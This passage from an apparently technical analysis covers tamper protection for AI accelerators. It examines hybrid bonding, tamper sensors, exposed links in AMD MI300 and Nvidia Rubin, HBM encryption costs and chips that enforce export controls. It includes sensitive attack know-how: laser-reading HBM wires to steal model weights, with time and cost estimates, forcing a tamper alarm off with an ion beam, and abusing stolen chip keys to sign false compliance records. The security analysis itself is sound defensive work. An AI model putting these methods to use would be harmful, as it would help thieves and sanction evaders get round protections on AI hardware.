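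This sensitivity could cause false alarms. The method detected a stopped fan, and a chip that erased its keys whenever its fan stopped would eventually disable itself because of an ordinary fan failure. Replacing the heatsink might also trigger the erasure. Mosavirik and Tajik expect their method to detect someone thinning the silicon, but they had no polishing machine to test this.

In 2025, Monfared and colleagues at the same university published a successor, a sensor that checks neighbouring chiplets. It has 32 blocks spread over one die of an FPGA, each with a circuit that draws current and a sensor that measures the effect. For each check, the verifier randomly picks which blocks and frequencies to use, so an attacker can't simply replay an old answer. The random choice also lets a remote customer check the package. But somebody must first measure a genuine part in the same way, and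 the researchers tested the sensor only against hidden circuits and changes to the interposer.

### Opening a chip that is switched off

Sensors do not work without power, so an attacker can remove a cover undetected while the processor is off. However, the chip must be running for the attacker to read data in motion, and the damage is still there when it starts. The chip therefore has to check itself for damage before it loads any secret, and be able to act on the result.

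| Defence | If someone opens the chip while it is off | What it needs to respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover whose removal destroys wiring | The circuit breaks at once | Nothing | Only proposed |
| Cover with a monitored conductor | The break should show at the next start | Power, and a secret to erase or a circuit to disable | Only proposed |
| Copper line on the back | The cut should show at the next start | Power, and a secret to erase or a circuit to disable | Cutting test on a single die |
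| Impedance monitoring | The change should show at the next start | Power, a stored reference profile and a secret to erase | Tested on one board |

A chip can easily erase a secret held in memory that it can overwrite. If the key is stored in fuses, the chip can't restore the blown ones, but it might blow the rest so that the key is lost. Neither response helps if the attacker can read the key without starting the chip, for example by examining the fuses under a microscope.

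The processor doesn't hold model weights when it is off, so it can't protect them by erasing them. It could erase its identity key instead. If the owner of the weights sends them only to machines with a valid attestation, the opened processor would never receive them.

Cetin and colleagues report that attackers can, without opening the chip, bypass both the sensors that detect sudden disturbances in FPGAs and the key erasure that should follow.

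A chip might not need to respond to tampering if it doesn't store its key. Mosavirik and Tajik list protective enclosures whose capacitance acts as a physical fingerprint. If a chip computed its key from such a fingerprint each time it started, damaging the enclosure would destroy the key even with the power off. A bonded cover might supply the fingerprint, but the chip would have to compute exactly the same key from it as the cover aged and its temperature changed. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a hybrid-bonded part.

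### Practising on a spare

AI accelerators are on sale, so an attacker can take several apart before touching the target. The attacker would learn from these spares how deep the hard layer lies, where the monitored chain runs and which circuits are decoys. Structures that destroy the chip during tampering would ruin some spares, but the attacker would also learn from each failure what to avoid.

Fingerprints should hold up better, because they vary from chip to chip. Mosavirik and Tajik argue that a spare's impedance profile wouldn't match the target's, and that gluing a heatsink back on wouldn't restore the original profile. They tested neither argument, though both are reasonable.

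The attacker may not need to match the profile. The chip compares the new profile with the stored one to produce a yes-or-no signal, and the circuit for that signal is probably in the same place on every copy. Someone who had found it on a spare chip could try to force it to "no alarm" on the target with an ion beam while the power was off. Miki and colleagues suggest a start-up test of whether the detector can still switch. This would catch a detector stuck in one state, but perhaps not a cut further along the wire. A key computed from the fingerprint would be harder to attack this way because there would be no alarm signal to force.

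### Letting the heat out

A cover on the back of the top die lies between the transistors and the cooler, so heat must pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer is the heat flow per unit area multiplied by the layer's thickness and divided by its thermal conductivity. A processor that spreads 500 watts over 8 square centimetres has a heat flow of 625,000 watts per square metre. If the light-blocking strips and their insulator are 4 micrometres thick in total and conduct heat about as well as the buried pad layer measured earlier (1.76 to 4.34 watts per metre-kelvin), they would add 0.6 to 1.4 degrees. A silicon slab 100 micrometres thick would add about half a degree.

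Hot spots could be a bigger problem. If part of the die produced ten times the average heat, the strips could add up to 14 degrees there, although some of the heat would spread sideways. A bonded cover should still be much easier to cool through than a glued one. A 20-micrometre layer of ordinary epoxy, which conducts about 0.3 watts per metre-kelvin, would add about 40 degrees on average. Diamond conducts heat far better than silicon, so a good diamond layer might even improve cooling. These are rough estimates, and there seem to be no published measurements of a protective cover on a processor of this power.

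The Kobe chip drew only 21.6 milliamperes, so its tests don't show whether a chip drawing hundreds of watts could be cooled. Thinning a large processor to 40 micrometres would make its hot spots worse. Many powerful processors also have metal between the die and the lid to carry heat away, and this metal would short-circuit an exposed copper line unless an insulating layer covered it. That layer would slow the heat a little more.

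Impedance monitoring doesn't block heat, but it is hard to use on a hot, busy processor. The tests stopped at 45 °C, and confidence was already falling. Other chips on the same power supply also disturb the readings when their current draw varies. Mosavirik and Tajik suggest measuring while those chips are idle or raising the alarm threshold, though a higher threshold would make the method less sensitive.

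Overheating is itself a crude indication of tampering, though an attacker can avoid it by running the processor slowly. The chip could still compare its temperature with its power use and treat an unusually high temperature at low power as a sign that the cooler is missing.

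## Which connections stay exposed in AI accelerators

Covers and sensors protect the whole package. Inside it, an accelerator's data crosses several kinds of joint, and hybrid bonding has replaced only some of them. Other links run across the circuit board, where an attacker can reach them without opening anything. AMD's MI300 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin are useful to compare because the MI300 depends on hybrid bonding, while Nvidia has described no hybrid bonds in Rubin.

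### Two accelerators, joint by joint

AMD has newer accelerators than the MI300 family, which it launched in December 2023, but it has published an unusual amount of detail about this one. In the MI300X, eight compute dies sit in pairs on four larger I/O dies, which hold 256 megabytes of cache and the connections to memory and the rest of the system. The MI300A replaces two of the compute dies with three CPU dies. *3.5D Packaging for Heterogeneous Integration* (Buch, 2024) describes hybrid bonds between the compute dies and the I/O dies, and a silicon interposer that links the I/O dies to each other and to eight stacks of HBM.

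AMD's material points to face-to-back stacking. Signals between a compute die and its I/O die pass through TSVs in the I/O die, which would be unnecessary if the two dies were bonded front to front. AMD also uses the same basic bonding process for V-Cache, and *2nd Gen 3D V-Cache* (2024), an AMD presentation, shows both dies in that product face down. The compute dies' wiring therefore blocks a laser from reaching the parts of the I/O dies beneath it, while the backs of the compute dies face the cooler.

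The backs of those dies are covered with blank carrier silicon. Infrared light passes through it, though the joint beneath limits how finely a solid immersion lens can focus the light. AMD uses indium between the silicon and the lid. Indium melts at about 157 °C, well below ordinary solder, so the lid should be fairly easy to remove.

Not every hybrid-bonded accelerator will share this layout. All About Circuits describes a Broadcom platform that stacks the most critical dies face-to-face.

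Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, dates from January 2026, and Nvidia says its chips are in full production. It combines Vera, a general-purpose processor, with Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists two compute dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM4 for each Rubin GPU and mentions no die beneath them. Rubin is therefore close to the older arrangement of dies side by side.

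The table includes three types of link on the board. PCIe is the standard connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators. NVLink is Nvidia's connection between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C connects a GPU to a Vera processor. The last column shows the least equipped attacker who might reach each link.

| Link | Joint in AMD MI300 (2023) | Joint in Nvidia Vera Rubin (2026) | Encryption | Who could reach it |
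|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die to base die | Hybrid bonds | None described | None known | Rented laboratory, by laser through the compute die |
| Die to die, sideways | Microbumps and silicon interposer | Probably microbumps and an interposer or bridge | None known | Rented laboratory, where the back of a die is in view |
| Processor to HBM | Microbumps and silicon interposer | Probably microbumps and an interposer or bridge | None known | Rented laboratory, where the back of a die is in view |
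| Layers within HBM | Microbumps and TSVs | Solder and TSVs | None known | Rented laboratory, after grinding off dies |
| Package to board | Board contacts, carrying PCIe and other links | Board contacts, carrying PCIe and NVLink-C2C | Rubin: yes; MI300: none known | Owner with a custom board |
| Accelerator to accelerator | Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link | NVLink, through switches | Rubin: yes; MI300: none known | Owner with a custom board |
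| Host memory | MI300X: modules on the server's board; MI300A: none | LPDDR5X memory on removable modules | By the host processor, in its confidential mode | Owner with a cheap board |

The links on the board are the easiest to reach, and Nvidia has concentrated its encryption there. Reaching the links inside the package takes a laboratory, and neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to encrypt them. In AMD's MI300A, the CPU cores share the HBM with the GPU compute dies, so the board has no separate main memory and no exposed link to it. Rubin's memory modules are removable so that technicians can replace them easily, but an attacker could fit a board into the same slot to intercept traffic.

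### Hybrid bonding's next steps

The date for hybrid bonding in HBM keeps slipping. Samsung committed in May 2025 to using it for HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026). In August 2026 Jaesik Lee of SK hynix, which supplies around 70% of the HBM for Vera Rubin, told the Hot Chips conference that the method would not be ready for HBM4E, the next version. That makes HBM5 the earliest possibility, and Counterpoint Research expects full-scale production around 2029 to 2030. SK hynix had reportedly ordered its first production machine for hybrid bonding by March 2026, for about $15 million. No later announcement seems to have brought the date forward.

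The delay is mostly due to stack height. Manufacturers grind the tops of the processor and the memory level to expose bare silicon for the cooler, so a memory stack can't be taller than the 775 micrometres of an unthinned processor wafer. JEDEC, the memory standards body, raised its own limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4, which left enough room for solder. The industry is now discussing 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks, which would postpone the change again.

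SK hynix wants hybrid bonding because it improves cooling and saves space. According to the company, it would lower thermal resistance in a 20-layer stack by about 35% and allow each memory die to be up to 24% thicker. The security benefit would be small because all the data in a stack leaves through the bottom die. An attacker who wants the model weights would rather monitor the link to the processor than open a joint between layers.

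Two other changes would affect that link directly. One is a custom base die, the bottom die of an HBM stack, designed for a particular customer. In some plans it takes over the memory controller, the circuit that turns a processor's requests into memory commands. The link across the interposer then becomes an ordinary connection between two chiplets, with fewer and shorter wires, as in the Marvell design described earlier. An attacker could no longer substitute off-the-shelf memory. But if the designer also put the encryption in the new base die, data would still cross the interposer unencrypted, so the processor has to encrypt data before sending it.

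Stacking the memory on the processor would be the bigger change, and it would remove the interposer wires between them. AMD considered such a design for the Frontier supercomputer, with chiplets and HBM on an active interposer, but dropped it because the assembly needed too many extra steps and the heat would have exceeded what coolers could handle at the time. AMD bonds cache memory to its processors, but cache is far too small for a large model's weights. No major AI accelerator on sale appears to carry its HBM on top of its compute dies.

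### Why Nvidia leaves HBM unencrypted

Nvidia introduced full confidential computing with the H100 GPU in 2023. In this mode, the hardware keeps a customer's code and data secret from whoever runs the machine. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, states the goal of preventing "interposers" on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. Here, interposers are boards that an attacker inserts, not the silicon slabs under the dies. The paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

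Within that scope, the GPU encrypts everything that leaves it with AES-GCM, which also attaches a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. Each message uses a new counter value, so identical messages look different on the wire and replayed messages fail the check. The GPU also disables JTAG, a common port for testing and debugging chips, which closes one route to the test paths described earlier. Before a GPU passes to another customer, its firmware wipes the memory and blocks access until the wipe is finished.

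The data in HBM is not encrypted. Nvidia considers memory inside the package secure against common physical tools such as interposition boards, and leaving it unencrypted preserves the GPU's full memory bandwidth. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a firewall instead blocks outside access to a protected region, which can cover, for example, 90% of the memory, but the firewall cannot stop someone from reading signals directly from the wires.

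The threat model also excludes opening the package to probe the link to HBM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from the same IBM-led team, attributes this to the dense wiring, the protective layers over it, and the high chance that an attempt would permanently damage the silicon.

That argument is strong against needles and ion beams but weaker against lasers, since Deric and colleagues read interposer drivers on the VU9P without touching a wire or cutting into a die. The risk of damage also doesn't deter someone stealing model weights, who can try again on another processor. The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears a curious cloud employee, but much less so for one who fears a government that owns the machine.

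Rubin extends the encryption without changing that boundary. Nvidia lists encrypted PCIe, encrypted NVLink between GPUs and encrypted NVLink-C2C between processors, which together form one protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The list includes neither HBM nor the link between the two compute dies, although VentureBeat describes the result as encryption of "every bus". The list may be incomplete, but if Nvidia had encrypted its fastest memory, it would probably advertise that.

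### Reading the HBM link

HBM uses the same data wires in both directions. When a model loads, the processor's large drivers send the weights to memory, and a laser could in principle read the weights at those drivers. When the model runs, the memory sends the weights back. The processor's drivers are then switched off but still connected to the wire, so the wire's voltage should affect the light they reflect. Nobody appears to have tested either case on an accelerator.

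Rubin's compute dies probably expose these drivers, since Nvidia describes nothing covering their backs. The MI300 is a harder target because its I/O dies, which hold the memory connections, lie mostly face down under other silicon. A compute die on top would block the laser, but blank structural silicon would let it through. AMD bonds structural silicon beside the upper die in V-Cache and also uses it in the MI300, so the laser may be able to reach some of the memory drivers. At the other end of the wire, the base die of the HBM stack is buried under the memory dies.

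By a rough calculation, an attacker reading Rubin's HBM data wires one at a time would need about six hours to read them all. SK hynix's 16-layer stacks hold 48 gigabytes, so 12-layer stacks hold 36, and Rubin's 288 gigabytes would need eight of them. At 2,048 data wires per stack, that makes 16,384 wires. Rubin's HBM delivers 22 terabytes per second, so one pass through the whole memory takes 13 milliseconds. The estimate assumes an average of 100 passes per wire, as in the VU9P experiment.

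An opened processor would have to run much slower to stay cool. At a hundredth of full speed, six hours of work would take 25 days, and moving the beam between wires, at a minute per wire, would add 11 days. At the $300 an hour quoted earlier for a microscope and its operator, the full 36 days would cost around $260,000.

This is close to a best case for the attacker. Every pass has to repeat with exactly the same timing, the alignment has to hold for weeks, and the attacker first has to find all the drivers and work out which address each bit belongs to. AMD's design makes this last step harder by switching to another stack after every 4 kilobytes and scrambling the address to choose the stack. An owner who controls the software could load known data to learn the pattern.

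Model size matters more. Nvidia expects models with ten trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Rubin GPUs. With one microscope, the work would then take about three and a half years instead of 36 days, and the cost would rise to roughly $9 million. A state could afford that and use several microscopes, but most thieves would find it easier to bribe an employee or break into the software.

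### Guarding one link of several

One view is that stacking protects the most valuable traffic in the package. The links between compute dies and the dies beneath them are the busiest. In the MI300, the cache supplies up to 17 terabytes per second, compared with 5.3 from the HBM. These links carry the weights, the customer's data and all the intermediate results unencrypted, and hybrid bonding makes them the hardest to contact.

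A model's weights reach the cache from HBM, so an attacker can read them before they get there. Hybrid bonding protects only data that stays inside the stack, which may include short-lived intermediate results. Much of the data stored about a customer's prompt is too large for the cache and goes to HBM, or even to the host's main memory. Nvidia promotes Rubin partly for its ability to move such data to the host's LPDDR5X.

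The hybrid bonds in an MI300 don't make it any harder for a laboratory attacker to steal weights until AMD also protects the path to the HBM. Against this attacker, strengthening one connection is worthless while a weaker one is still exposed.

A link that is easy to reach isn't necessarily weak. The PCIe wires on a Rubin board are far easier to reach than the HBM wires, but an eavesdropper gets encrypted data. The weakest link depends on the attacker and the target. Someone with a soldering iron can't reach the HBM link, and a thief after an identity key gains nothing from reading that link if the key never leaves its die. For that thief, the joint between dies matters only if it hides the circuits that handle the key.

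Stacking may also help indirectly. A designer can place the memory connections in the lower die and cover them completely with compute dies, so that a laser cannot reach either end of the HBM link. An attacker would then have to reach the buried interposer wires. The MI300 may come close to this design by accident.

### What it would cost to encrypt HBM

A third view is that encryption and authentication make packaging secondary. If everything that leaves a die is unreadable and any change is detectable, it hardly matters how easily an attacker can touch the wires. Nvidia has sensibly taken this approach on the board, where no physical barrier would stop a determined owner.

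Encryption needs the right checks, and it can still leave useful information exposed. The 2025 attacks on server memory buses succeeded against encrypted memory because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Gu, Valdez and colleagues recorded 4,394 encrypted transfers between a processor and an H100. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate a message's size from its timing. The researchers also found that some control data on one channel was neither encrypted nor signed. They reported their findings to Nvidia and proposed making every operation take the same time or adding random delays.

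How much encryption slows transfers depends on where it happens. On the H100, the host processor encrypts data in software and leaves it in a shared buffer, which limits transfers to about 4 gigabytes per second, although a PCIe connection of that generation can carry about 64 in each direction. Rubin encrypts the link in hardware, and Nvidia claims near-native performance.

Rubin's HBM carries 22 terabytes per second. An AES engine that encrypts one 16-byte block per clock cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes per second, so Rubin would need around 690 of them. Each picojoule that encryption uses per bit adds 176 watts. At 0.2 picojoules per bit, which efficient hardware might achieve, the total would be 35 watts, a small share of a large accelerator's power.

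Those numbers are large, but Rubin already encrypts NVLink traffic at up to 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, about a sixth of what HBM carries.

Authentication has more overhead because the tags need storage. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data would use a fifth of the memory and bandwidth, leaving about 230 of Rubin's 288 gigabytes for data. One tag for every 4,096 bytes would take up only 0.4% of the memory, but the processor would have to read all 4,096 bytes to check any of them, which wastes bandwidth when a program needs scattered values.

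Model weights suit large blocks because the processor reads them in long runs. They also don't change while the model runs, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying an old copy. A designer could therefore give the weights large tagged blocks and use a scheme with more overhead only for data that changes. The processor would still have to decrypt at nearly full memory speed, because weights make up much of the traffic.

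Packaging still matters even with perfect encryption, because the keys and the decrypted data have to exist somewhere inside the processor. On the MI300, they would exist on both sides of the hybrid bond if the I/O die did the decrypting. A designer could also encrypt the data crossing the bond, at two or three times the HBM's data rate, or rely on the bond being hard to reach. Relying on physical inaccessibility makes more sense there than anywhere else in the package.

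### Secrets in chips that the adversary owns

Some export-control and arms-control proposals would build compliance checks into AI chips. A chip might prove its approximate location, run only with a current licence, or sign a record of its computations for an inspector to check. All three approaches need a secret inside the chip and trusted circuits that act on it, and all assume that the chip's owner may try to cheat.

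This is a much harsher setting than the one Nvidia designed for. A cloud customer's adversary has a business to protect and may have the machine open for hours, while a government that evades export controls can keep thousands of chips for years and have national laboratories work on them. Such an owner would try the attacks that Nvidia's threat model leaves out of scope.

Nertney writes that Nvidia burns a different private identity key into the fuses of every H100 and destroys all its own copies during manufacturing. Gu, Valdez and colleagues add that only one security processor on the die can use the key. Because the keys differ, an attacker who extracts one can impersonate only that chip, and Nvidia can revoke its certificate. But the attacker can sign any number of new statements with the stolen key, so an inspector who relied on the signatures would have to notice that one chip's key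 was signing for a whole data centre.

Hybrid bonding could help such a scheme by letting a designer bury the security processor and its fuses under a compute die. Grinding away the compute die to reach them would destroy the part of the chip the owner wants to use, though an owner who wanted only the key, to impersonate a chip, might accept that loss. Power measurements or a carelessly designed test path could still expose the key.

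Hybrid bonding would also let a designer make the security processor a separate die without creating an easy target for interposition. Before the H100, Nvidia's Ampere servers used an external microcontroller to check the GPU's firmware, and an owner can reach a separate chip's connections on a board. A security die bonded to the processor would be nearly as hard to separate as circuits on the same die. It could be made on an older process or in a factory that the inspecting country trusts, though the company that bonds the two dies would also have to be honest.

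Making each chip harder to break helps most when the owner has to break many of them. If every chip enforces its own limit, the owner has to defeat each one separately, unless a software flaw defeats them all. At one week of laboratory work per chip, 10,000 chips would take a single team about 190 years. If a scheme only checks signatures, a few stolen keys could be enough, so the extra work per chip matters less. A scheme that put the same secret in every chip would gain least, because extracting it from one chip would defeat them all.

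Signed records of computation are also vulnerable because the H100 doesn't authenticate the weights and results it reads back from HBM. Even if the security processor correctly reports which software it started, someone who could alter the HBM traffic could make a genuine chip sign a false record. Altering that traffic inside a package is much harder than reading it, and nobody is known to have done it. An inspector who relies on such records for many years would still want authentication tags on the HBM data. Hybrid bonds between the compute dies and the I/O dies can't replace those tags.

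Encrypted links can also hinder inspectors. A tap on the cables between accelerators could help show whether they were working together on a large training run, but with Rubin's encrypted NVLink it would show little more than the volume and timing of the traffic. Inspectors would have to rely more on what the chips report, and therefore on the secrets stored inside them.
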